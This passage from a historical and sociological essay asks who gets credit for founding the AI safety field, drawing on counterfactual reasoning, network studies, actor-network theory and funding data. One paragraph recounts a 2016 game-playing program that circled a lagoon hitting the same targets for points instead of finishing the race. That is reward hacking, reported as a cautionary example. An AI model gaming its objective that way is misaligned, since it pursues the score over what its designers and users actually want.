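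Ngo also thought the seven years between Vinge's essay and the Singularity Institute weren't a long gap. That is reasonable if the idea became available in 1993, but if it became available with Good's article in 1965, the gap was 35 years and Dai's puzzle is harder to solve.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Ngo asked why the field's later recruits seemed less likely to found anything. He suggested that the founders had lived through a unique period when blogging was new. This can't explain the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, six years before Overcoming Bias, though it may help explain the recruiting that followed. He also suggested that founders look brilliant partly because everyone else works inside a framework the founders built. If so, some of their apparent superiority comes from having founded the field, so it can't explain why they founded it.

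Dai's own answer was that founding the field took a rare combination of circumstances. This is hard to test with one case, but it fits the people who came close. Dai went into cryptography, Vinge stayed off the mailing lists, Joy wanted to stop the research, and Hibbard wrote a book but built no organisation. Yudkowsky was worried about AI and had plenty of free time, an audience on the Extropian list, and two friends who wanted to start an organisation. Few people have all of these at once, though each is fairly common.

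### Removing one person

If the combination was rare, we can ask what would have happened without the person who had it. Historians can't observe this, but they can make their guesses explicit. They can imagine removing one person at a particular date, list what that person did afterwards, and look for someone who was already doing each thing or was about to. The stand-in has to be independent of the person removed. For example, Shulman can't replace Yudkowsky if Shulman came to the subject through Yudkowsky's mailing list.

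The last step is to estimate how long the stand-in would have taken. The table gives rough judgements, assuming Yudkowsky is removed in early 2000 and Bostrom in early 2005.

| Person removed | What they did | Likely stand-ins | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Warned about advanced AI | Vinge, Joy, Posner | None |
| Yudkowsky | Asked how to give a superintelligence good values | Bostrom, Hibbard | 1 to 3 years |
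| Yudkowsky | Helped start an organisation | Brian and Sabine Atkins, Bostrom | Up to 5 years |
| Yudkowsky | Recruited through essays and forums | Hanson, in part | 5 to 15 years |
| Bostrom | Stated the main theses | Yudkowsky, Omohundro | 0 to 3 years |
| Bostrom | Opened a university institute | Academics at Cambridge | About 8 years |
| Bostrom | Wrote a widely read book | Russell, the journalist James Barrat | 0 to 5 years |

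The argument that Yudkowsky was indispensable rests on the fact that nobody started an organisation devoted to making superhuman AI safe from 1965 to 2000. If there was a fixed chance *p* each year that someone would, the probability of 35 years without a founder is (1 − *p*)³⁵. That is only about 4% if *p* is 9%, so *p* was probably lower. The average wait for another founder would be 11 years even at 9%, and 33 years at 3%. Nobody else seemed likely to write almost daily about reasoning and AI for two or three years, either. Hanson had the blog and the readers, but he expected a slower and less dangerous transition and had other interests.

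The weak point is the assumption that the chance stayed fixed. Computers got faster, mailing lists brought worried people together, and by 2000 the Atkinses were discussing a new organisation. Bostrom opened his institute in 2005. Timelines Wiki quotes MIRI's judgement that Posner's analysis seemed "intellectually independent" of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so serious people were coming to the subject by other routes. Even if no one had acted by then, the rapid progress of machine learning after 2012 would have alarmed somebody. On this view, Yudkowsky brought the field's founding forward by perhaps ten years. He also gave it a particular culture, which a later founder would probably not have reproduced.

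Bostrom's defenders would start by pointing out that in 2005 Oxford was the only university with an institute that took the danger from advanced AI seriously. The comparable centre at Cambridge launched only in 2013, according to Timelines Wiki. Effective altruism also began in Oxford, so Bostrom's institute was close by when the movement's members were deciding which causes to support. *Superintelligence* came out just as deep learning was making the subject urgent. If the book had come out five years later, in 2019, OpenAI and several university centres would already have started.

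The case against crediting Bostrom is that other people were ready to warn about superhuman AI by 2014. Barrat had published *Our Final Invention*, on the same danger, in 2013. In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* appeared, Russell, Hawking and two other physicists gave a similar warning in a British newspaper. Russell published his own book in 2019. But some of this would not have happened without Bostrom. One of the physicists, Max Tegmark, had written a paper with him in 2005 on the risk of a doomsday catastrophe.

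Yudkowsky and Bostrom are usually each other's best substitutes, so removing them one at a time can make both look dispensable, even if the field needed at least one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field had a 90% chance of existing by 2015 with both men, 70% with only Yudkowsky, 60% with only Bostrom and 20% with neither. Removing only Yudkowsky lowers the chance by 30 percentage points and removing only Bostrom lowers it by 20. Those drops add up to 50 points, but removing both men lowers the chance by 70.

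Game theorists would typically share out the missing 20 points using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could arrive. Yudkowsky adds 50 points if he comes first and 30 if he comes second, for an average of 40. Bostrom adds 40 if he comes first and 20 if he comes second, for an average of 30, so the shares now add up to 70. A complete calculation would include the Atkinses, Hanson, the donors and many others, and every percentage would be a guess.

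Losing a prominent person can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examines the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists after they died. The scientists' collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other researchers published about 8% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from newcomers. Perhaps some academics would have entered AI safety sooner if it had not been so closely tied to Yudkowsky and the singularity. The comparison is limited, because these scientists led subfields that other people already wanted to enter, whereas in 2000 there was hardly any AI safety field for Yudkowsky to keep people out of.

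### Brokers in the recent network

Researchers who have records of who worked with whom can remove people from a network directly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* contains the largest such analysis of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two authors who had written a paper together. Then they found the shortest chain of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers.

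The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of those shortest paths. Roytburg and Miller compared this with two kinds of artificial network. In the first, they kept each author's number of connections but rewired them at random, and the top 1% lay on 38.3% of the paths. So the concentration isn't simply a result of some people having many co-authors. In the second, they kept the real connections but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", and the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from the general shape of the network, in which a few people connect everyone, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics.

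Roytburg and Miller also tested how fragile the links were by deleting the best-connected authors. With 100 deleted, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. They take this as a sign that the two communities depend on a few individuals, but the share also fell to zero in both artificial networks. The test also assumes that nobody takes the deleted authors' place. A researcher who loses one co-author can find another, so the historical version of the test has to look for replacements.

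The 58.0% figure describes brokers, who connect two communities that already exist, so it doesn't show that a few people made the field. Someone could found AI safety without ever writing a paper with an ethics researcher, and a student who joined in 2021 could become an important broker by 2025. The data also begin twenty years after the Singularity Institute opened, and Roytburg and Miller say the data leave out earlier foundational work. Books and forum posts, where Yudkowsky and Bostrom did most of their writing, are excluded too.

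A network study of the founding would need the dated messages from the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists. Researchers could then see who was discussing the dangers of AI before Yudkowsky arrived, who joined only after he did, and whether those people talked mainly to him or to one another.

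## Tracing how allies were recruited: actor-network theory

Actor-network theory, which the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed with others in the 1980s, is a way of describing how a field won its supporters. Its followers explain a success by tracing how someone recruited people, texts, money and machines as allies and held them together. A map of contacts can't show this, because two people can exchange messages for years without either joining the other's cause. Followers of the theory also explain why one or two people get the credit for work that many did.

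### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, followed three marine biologists who wanted to restock a bay in Brittany with scallops. In Japan they had seen scallop farmers hang nets in the sea for larvae to attach to and grow on, out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same. Callon divided the biologists' campaign into four steps, which can overlap.

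The biologists began by defining the problem so that others needed them to solve it, a step Callon calls problematisation. They argued that three parties needed to know whether the larvae would anchor. The fishermen needed the answer to protect their future income, other scientists to understand a little-studied species, and the scallops to survive. Callon calls such a question an "obligatory passage point" because everyone has to go through it to get what they want.

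The biologists then had to draw the others in and keep rivals away. Callon calls this *interessement*, from the Latin for being in between. The nets did this physically by coming between the larvae and the starfish. The biologists used meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock to draw in the fishermen's representatives.

The third step, enrolment, fixes each party's role, usually after some bargaining. The biologists tried different depths and materials until enough larvae attached. Their scientific colleagues accepted the rather low numbers on condition that the biologists credit earlier work that had predicted the result. The fishermen's delegates agreed to everything without discussion.

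The last step is mobilisation, in which a few represent many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented all the fishermen. By November 1974 the three biologists could speak for both groups in a lecture theatre in Brest.

The alliance then broke down, which Callon calls dissidence. In later years the nets stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen ignored their delegates and fished out the protected reserve.

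Callon deliberately used the same vocabulary for scallops as for people, and wrote of "negotiating" with larvae. He left open what drives a scallop. His point was that the project would fail if the larvae didn't attach, whatever the people had agreed. An actor in this sense is anything that affects whether the alliance holds, whether or not it has intentions. Texts and machines therefore count as actors too. The biologists couldn't bring the bay to Brest, so they brought a graph, and without it they would have had little to show their colleagues.

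### How Pasteur got the credit

*The Pasteurization of France* (Latour, 1988) examines the much more famous case of Louis Pasteur, whom the French credited with revolutionising medicine through his work on microbes. Latour read issues of the *Revue Scientifique*, a general science weekly, from 1870 to 1919, and was surprised that in the early years its contributors wrote so little about Pasteur and wrote about hygiene instead.

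The hygienists already wanted cleaner cities and healthier workers, but they thought almost anything could cause disease, so they had to fight it everywhere at once. The subjects at their 1876 congress ranged from water and gymnastics to alcoholism and the saving habits of labourers. Microbes gave them specific targets. Surgeons had a similar reason to be interested. In 1888 the surgeon Kirmisson pointed out that cities no longer had to replace their old hospitals at a cost of millions, provided surgeons kept wounds free of germs.

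Hygienists and surgeons therefore took up the microbe for their own purposes and carried it to places where Pasteur had never worked. Latour claims more generally that even a brilliant idea "never moves of its own accord"; somebody has to want it, and usually changes it along the way.

Latour then separates the primary mechanism, building the alliances that produce a movement, from the secondary mechanism, attributing the whole movement to one of its members. He borrowed the idea from Tolstoy, who described in *War and Peace* how thousands of confused people produced the battles that historians credit to the genius of Napoleon or Kutuzov.

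The physiologist Charles Richet used both kinds of explanation in one 1895 article on the diphtheria serum. He wrote that every discovery in bacteriology "emanates directly from M. Pasteur", although Pasteur had contributed little to the serum. He also wrote that discoveries owe more to anonymous collaboration than scientists' pride lets them admit. Richet had a reason to remember the anonymous collaborators, since he had helped give the first serum injection to a human.

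Latour's best evidence that the mechanisms are separate is a comparison with England. He thinks English bacteriologists almost certainly arranged their laboratories much as the French did, but only the French attributed everything to bacteriology, and bacteriology to one man. The comparison suits a question about credit because the work was similar and the attribution differed. But Latour gives it only a few lines and doesn't say what caused the difference. The French had just lost a war to Prussia and badly wanted a national hero, while the English had Joseph Lister, who had introduced antiseptic surgery.

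Latour's secondary mechanism covers cases where one person gets credit for very different kinds of work, whereas the Matthew effect concerns comparable work. A surgeon who disinfects a wound and an engineer who digs a drain can both have their contributions credited to Pasteur. Founding a field also takes many different kinds of contributions, so Latour's account suits it better than the Matthew effect does.

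### Recruiting machine learning researchers

In early 2014 the people who worried about superintelligent machines had a few institutes and a busy forum, but very few allies among the researchers building AI. By the end of 2016 they had many more. Callon's four steps help trace this change.

Bostrom defined the problem in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. As Burden and colleagues recount, he imagined a superintelligent system that is given the job of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for only a million paperclips doesn't help, because the system can never be quite certain of its count, so it converts the planet into a machine for recounting them. Bostrom concluded that people had to solve this "control problem" before anyone built such a system. If he was right, anyone who wanted the benefits of advanced AI first needed a solution to a problem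 on which he, Yudkowsky and their colleagues were almost the only specialists.

Most machine learning researchers did not go through this passage point. Many dismissed the book as philosophy. Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known researchers, said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A passage point is obligatory only if people can't avoid it, and in 2014 an AI researcher could have a good career without thinking about control.

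The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 helped draw researchers in. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded the year before, organised it and kept journalists out. This was *interessement* in nearly Callon's literal sense, because the organisers put a closed door between the researchers and newspapers that often illustrated the subject with killer robots from films. The guests included Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who now get most of the credit, also attended as guests rather than organisers, as did Hanson, Vinge and Hibbard, whom short histories leave out.

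An open letter from the conference set out the roles. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote an accompanying list of research topics, which ranged from checking software for errors to law, employment and the long-term control of AI. Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three most prominent figures in deep learning.

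| Party | What they seem to have wanted | What the letter offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on long-term risk | Skilled people to work on control | A place for control on a mainstream research agenda |
| Academic AI researchers | Funding, and distance from scare stories | Respectable topics, some of which they already studied |
| AI companies | Public trust without a halt to development | A call for research, with no demand for limits |

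The middle column is partly guesswork. Callon would also object to treating these wishes as fixed, because he thinks parties work out what they want as they bargain. Musk's grant for safety research, which followed within days, also helped.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" completed the rewording in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their four co-authors wrote about "accidents" in machine learning systems. They said that bringing in superintelligence was unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and might make it needlessly speculative. Bostrom's paperclip maker did what its designers asked, but in a way they would have hated. The paper's cleaning robot, which knocks over a vase, has much the same fault, but a graduate student could build a small simulation of it and publish the result.

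The paper's five problems helped these researchers roughly as the microbe had helped the hygienists, by turning a worry about everything a superior intelligence might do into five places to start work. The paper also contains some evidence of recruitment. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it with others, had been in Puerto Rico, and the acknowledgements record that Christiano had one of the Future of Life Institute's grants.

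### Who came to speak for the field

After 2016 the field had several spokespeople. Bostrom spoke to the general public, Russell spoke as a senior computer scientist, and Amodei, Olah and Christiano could address machine learning researchers as colleagues.

They also spoke for machines. In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program steered the boat in circles around a lagoon and kept hitting the same three targets. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average. People have used the boat ever since as an example of what could go wrong with much more powerful systems. It serves the same purpose as Callon's hundred larvae and raises the same question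 of whether a few observed cases represent all the others.

Callon quotes the Italian saying *traduttore, traditore*, "translator, traitor". Someone who wins allies by rewording a problem may lose the original problem. Yudkowsky feared a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth, and an agenda about cleaning robots knocking over vases left out most of what frightened him. The founders gained hundreds of potential colleagues but lost control over what the field's central question was.

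They kept the founding credit anyway, as we would expect from Latour's distinction. Roytburg and Miller are a modern counterpart to Richet, tracing the field's later research to "Concrete Problems" but its origin to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Both claims may be reasonable, but a reader who remembers only the second, which is about who gets credit, will miss the conference, the letter and the paper.

A defender of the founders can reply that Tegmark and Amodei were also recruits. Tegmark had already worked with Bostrom, and Christiano had been part of the same circle for years before he worked on "Concrete Problems". On this view, the primary mechanism also leads back to the founders, at least partly. Latour's theory allows this, because some allies recruit more than others. It only requires the historian to show each link before crediting a founder with it.

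### The ally nobody controlled

The book and the conference would have achieved less if AI had not been advancing. Burden and colleagues report that the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010 and then about every 5.7 months until around 2015. Neural networks became good at recognising images in 2012 and soon learned to play Atari games about as well as people. In March 2016, three months before "Concrete Problems" appeared, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

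An actor-network account counts deep learning as an ally, alongside Russell and the open letter. Deep learning made powerful AI seem near enough to worry about and gave researchers working systems for safety experiments, neither of which a founder could have done. Before 2014, safety work had been largely theoretical. Burden and colleagues think deep learning encouraged the shift to experiments by giving researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

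This ally also gave an advantage to people who knew how to train neural networks, because the systems in question were no longer idealised reasoners. Few of these people came from LessWrong. Still, the founders were lucky to have such an ally, since Good had none in 1965 and recruited almost nobody.

### Objections to the theory

David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, attacked Latour's approach in a 1999 article, "Anti-Latour". Bloor wanted social causes for scientific beliefs, whether true or false, and thought Latour had given up on causes altogether. Two people can look at the same object and form different beliefs about it, so the object alone can't explain the difference. For example, Ng, Russell and LeCun all saw the same progress in deep learning, but only Russell concluded that it made loss of control an urgent problem. Listing deep learning as an ally doesn't explain why they disagreed.

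In his reply, *For Bloor and Beyond* (Latour, 1998), Latour acknowledged his debt to Bloor but said he could not keep Bloor's approach intact because it relied on an "impossible definition of the social world". Callon had already made the related point that sociologists disagree about classes, norms and interests at least as much as scientists disagree about nature, so they can't treat society as settled when they use it to explain science.

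In *Politics of Explanation*, Latour goes further and questions what people want from an explanation. He says we feel we have explained something when one item on a list accounts for several on another, and he considers this a general definition of power. The one item "stands for" the others, which then seem secondary. Attributing AI safety to "social forces" is the same kind of move as attributing it to Yudkowsky.

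That is a useful warning, but it doesn't answer Bloor. To learn why two people got the credit rather than ten, we need to compare cases in which similar alliances led to different attributions, as Latour briefly tried to do with England and France.

In a 1991 review, the historian Simon Schaffer argued that Latour let microbes act in the story much as Pasteur said they did, although rivals such as Robert Koch disputed Pasteur's experiments. If the story assumes Pasteur was right about microbes, his victory needs little explanation. Latour could answer that he took his list of actors from writers of the period, but this helps only if those writers were a fair sample, and Pasteur's admirers wrote a good deal of what Latour read. A historian of AI safety can avoid the mistake by counting only machines that existed. The boat program belongs on the list of actors for 2016, but a superintelligence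 that resists its makers doesn't, because including it would assume that the founders were right.

Historians objected on professional grounds too. Schuster (1989), in *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, accused Latour of overlooking the standards historians follow when they reconstruct events. Latour had never claimed to be a historian. He wrote in the Pasteur book that he used history "as a brain scientist uses a rat", cutting it up to see the mechanism. Admitting this doesn't remove the problem, because anyone who wants to know who recruited whom in 2015 needs to get the order of events right.

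Susan Leigh Star, an American sociologist, thought the theory's accounts took the manager's point of view. In an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991), she wrote that when Pasteur or any other executive is at the centre of a network, people attribute much of its work to him, "erasing the work of secretaries, wives, laboratory technicians". Latour can fairly say that he wrote his book to take credit away from Pasteur. But he gave most of it to hygienists and surgeons, who published in journals, while the laboratory's cleaners left no writing for him to read.

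The same is true of Puerto Rico. It is easy to find out that Musk and Bostrom attended, but much harder to learn who drew up the guest list, persuaded doubtful professors to come and redrafted the letter until they would sign it. Tegmark's co-founders, including Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, did some of this work, but they rarely appear in short histories of the field.

Star was also interested in people who don't fit a network. She was allergic to onions, and when she ordered a hamburger without them at McDonald's, she waited 45 minutes while other customers got their food almost at once. She learned to order the standard burger and scrape the onions off. The system worked smoothly for everyone else but made extra work for her, and someone who studied only its satisfied customers would not have noticed.

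Some AI researchers were in a similar position in 2016. In the same week that "Concrete Problems" appeared, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, published an article in the *New York Times* called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that talk of a future threat from superintelligence distracted people from the discrimination AI systems were already causing. An account that follows the recruiters' successes has no obvious place for her, except as someone they failed to enlist. She was also working to prevent harm from AI, so on a broad definition of AI safety, the network left out part of the field.

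### How to tell that someone was never recruited

Actor-network theory is useful as history only if it distinguishes allies from people who merely turned up. Callon made this distinction in his own study, where the fishermen's actions showed him that their delegates had never really secured their support. A historian of AI safety can look for the same kind of evidence.

The simplest test of whether a book recruited someone is whether they already held its view before it was published. Russell spoke about the risks of advanced AI on a conference panel in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence* came out, so Bostrom's book didn't recruit him, though it may have strengthened his case or given him a larger audience. To trace the idea further back, a historian would need Russell's earlier letters and lecture notes, which might show that he had met it in papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Good.

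Signing the 2015 letter is weaker evidence of concern about superintelligence than it seems, because the letter asked people only to support robust and beneficial AI, which almost anyone could. LeCun signed it, and in 2023 he called the fear that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He may never have changed his mind. Counting him as an ally on superintelligence because he signed would repeat the biologists' mistake with the fishermen.

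In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, challenged AI safety's claim to speak for experts. He had asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence, and 92.5% of the 80 who replied said it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that asking when superintelligence would arrive doesn't settle whether it would be dangerous. They were right about that, but the survey still suggests that many senior researchers felt no urgency more than a year after the open letter.

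The best evidence would be a change in what people did. If the letter recruited its signatories, they should have started to publish on safety, supervise students in it or hire people to work on it, and done so more than similar researchers who neither signed nor came to Puerto Rico. The organisers probably invited people who were already interested, so the comparison would have to start several years before 2015. A private email from a signatory saying they had signed as a favour to a friend would settle that person's case more quickly.

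## Tracing how a few large donors shape credit

Musk's 2015 gift helped recruit researchers, but gifts can also affect who gets remembered. A donor can pay one person to work in a field for decades, while someone with similar ideas has to earn a living elsewhere. Most of AI safety's charitable money has come from a handful of donors, so their choices could have had an unusually large effect on who gets credit.

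### The cycle of credibility

Latour spent two years in the mid-1970s observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The resulting book, *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar 1979), compares scientists to investors. A scientist with a good reputation wins a grant and spends it on staff and equipment, which produce data for papers. If colleagues find the papers useful, the scientist's reputation improves, and the scientist can then win a bigger grant. Latour and Woolgar called this the cycle of credibility and thought it had no end, because scientists keep reinvesting whatever they gain.

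They distinguished reward, which is recognition for past work, such as a prize, from credibility, which is the ability to go on doing science. One scientist, whom they call Dietrich, had little reward after ten years of work, with no awards and fewer than eight citations a year. But he had good credentials, reliable data and a post at a rich institute, and Germany was offering him laboratory space and technicians. In these terms, founding credit is a reward and a grant is credibility, and a person can have plenty of one and little of the other.

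The cycle works because scientists need one another's results for their own research, so they find out whom they can trust. One scientist at the laboratory doubted a colleague's claim about a peptide and tested it by injecting the peptide into a rat. Nothing happened, which confirmed his low opinion of both the claim and the colleague. In early AI safety, nobody could test a plan for a friendly superintelligence, and few people were trying to build on one. A donor's good opinion could therefore keep someone's work going for years without much correction from colleagues.

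### Just above and just below the line

Comparing people who won grants with people who didn't can't show that early funding leads to later funding, because the winners may be better researchers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) avoids this problem by studying a Dutch programme for recent PhDs, in which reviewers scored the applicants and everyone above a cut-off got a grant. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same scores, so which of them got grants was largely luck.

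Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the original €250,000. Publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Among narrow winners, 59% later applied for a particular mid-career grant and 26% won one. Among narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% won. The success rate among applicants was therefore 44% for previous winners and 25% for previous losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won, closing 30% of the 16-point gap. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, about 18% would have won, closing 52% of it. So something like a third to a half of the gap came from losers applying less, assuming that people who didn't apply would have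 done as well as those who did. The rest could come from reviewers favouring previous winners, or from winners having more time to write good proposals.

Later work supports the pattern but casts doubt on its size. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found a similar effect, with early grants leading to more research income but, overall, no other differences in academic output. When other researchers repeated the Dutch comparison across fourteen programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners got later funding, against 18% of narrow losers, a difference that chance could explain. In their full set of 109,624 applications, though, previous winners were clearly more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not consistently give them higher scores.

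If the same is true of AI safety, funding refusals may matter mostly because they lead people to leave the field. Someone who failed to get money for safety research in 2008 may have taken a programming job, and no historian would know to look for them.

### The funding record

The Singularity Institute's first donors were Yudkowsky's co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn as key funders up to 2012. Thiel put up $100,000 in 2006 to match other donations to the institute, and by 2013 his foundation had given it more than $1 million. He appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015. Tallinn kept giving. His grants, many of them for AI safety, reached $15 million to $20 million in 2021, mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency ether had risen.

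Musk's gift was much larger than the early donations. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. Bostrom received the largest grant, $1.5 million for a centre to study AI policy.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, it had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2024, or 12% of all its grants. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was a serious rival for a few months, opening in February 2022 and closing that November. The overview puts the fund's AI safety grants up to August at about $32 million, but some recipients may never have been paid in full. Many who received money after 11 August had to give it back.

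The most recent figures in the table come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who are looking for grants.

| Year | Donor | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel | $100,000 in matching funds for the Singularity Institute |
| 2015 | Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years for a new policy centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
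| 2021 | Cryptocurrency holders | $19.6 million to MIRI in two gifts, and $665 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million to AI safety projects |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | About $400 million in public grants |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion (forecast) |

Staff at AI companies may soon give more than any of these donors. Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah founded with five others, went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half its staff take part in a share-donation scheme. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable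 expressions" of intent.

Little of this money has moved yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money also isn't all for AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share of what the staff give. The company has separately set aside 5% of its shares for a fund, and *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) lists gifts to traditional charities and help for workers displaced by AI as examples of what the fund might do. Still, 1% of what the staff have pledged would be $230 million, more than half of Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025.

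### The largest donor's share

The funders in the bulletin's table gave about $554 million in 2025, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or 72%. The next largest were Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $60 million and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. The Herfindahl index for the funders' shares is 0.54, which gives an effective number of 1.8 donors. Founding credit, in the illustrative count of five accounts, had an effective number of 2.8 people. The money was even more concentrated than the credit, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

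The 72% is a rough figure. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's entry covers only its public grants. The table also leaves out spending by AI companies and governments. The 2023 estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* show how much that can matter. Open Philanthropy's $46 million was 57% of what the three main funds gave that year, but its share falls to 37% after adding the overview's estimates of $32 million for company safety teams and $11 million for academic research.

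For 2026, the forecasts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, with Coefficient's share down to 56%. Much of the difference comes from Longview and from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The bulletin observes that, apart from the foundation, the big funders have all been in the field for a long time.

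### Three ways donors could concentrate credit

Donors who can't judge the quality of a proposal may choose people they have heard of. This is the Matthew effect applied to grants, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, warns of it in science generally. The larger replication of the Dutch study found no consistent advantage in reviewers' scores, which is a reason for caution here. But those reviewers were assessing proposals in established subjects, and an AI safety donor in 2010 had much less information to judge by.

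Time pressure could have a similar effect, because it takes less time to check an applicant whom everyone already knows. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff argue for hiring and report that about 30 people there work on AI safety grants. To spend $1 billion in 2026, each of them would have to award about $33 million.

A preference for well-known applicants has more effect when there are few donors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each donor funds half of the well-known applicants and a fifth of the equally good unknown ones. If *n* donors decide independently and each says yes with probability *p*, an applicant's chance of getting at least one grant is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

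| Independent donors | Well-known applicants funded | Unknown applicants funded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 |

The unknown applicants nearly catch up when there are ten donors, but with only one they are far behind, and the Dutch study suggests that many of them won't try again. AI safety has also had fewer independent donors than a list of its funds would suggest. In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* records that the two were trying to become more independent of each other in 2023.

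Anthropic's staff could add thousands of donors who decide separately. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described them to Smith (2026) as a "bunch of individuals" in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But Smith also calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and if the donors all take its advice, they will behave much like one donor.

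The record of grants is mixed. Bostrom was already famous when he got the largest of the 2015 grants. But Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, and the next year it gave OpenAI eight times as much as MIRI. It also backed unknown people. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to some students' side project, which became MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes. Donors are bound to mention long shots that succeeded in their annual letters, so we can't tell from this one how often unknown applicants succeeded.

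Donors can also influence credit by paying for the books and training through which newcomers learn the field's history. Coefficient funds MATS, which started with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, as well as BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $28,000 to give winners of mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky. Some very able teenagers will have learned his name from it, though it isn't a history of AI safety.

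There are personal links too. Muehlhauser was running the donor-funded Singularity Institute when he published his history of the subject in 2012, and he later became a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by his employer, Coefficient Giving, names him among the staff who "deserve credit for their prescient work".

The claim that this spending favours Yudkowsky and Bostrom is only an inference, and some evidence points against it. Berger writes that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, and 80,000 Hours, a Coefficient grantee, says the field barely existed before 2017. Both accounts put the start of the field after *Superintelligence* and give more of the credit to donors and the people they trained. To find out which account newcomers learn, someone would have to check whom the main courses'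 reading lists present as founders. Comparing these lists with those of courses that take no money from these donors would show whether funding makes a difference.

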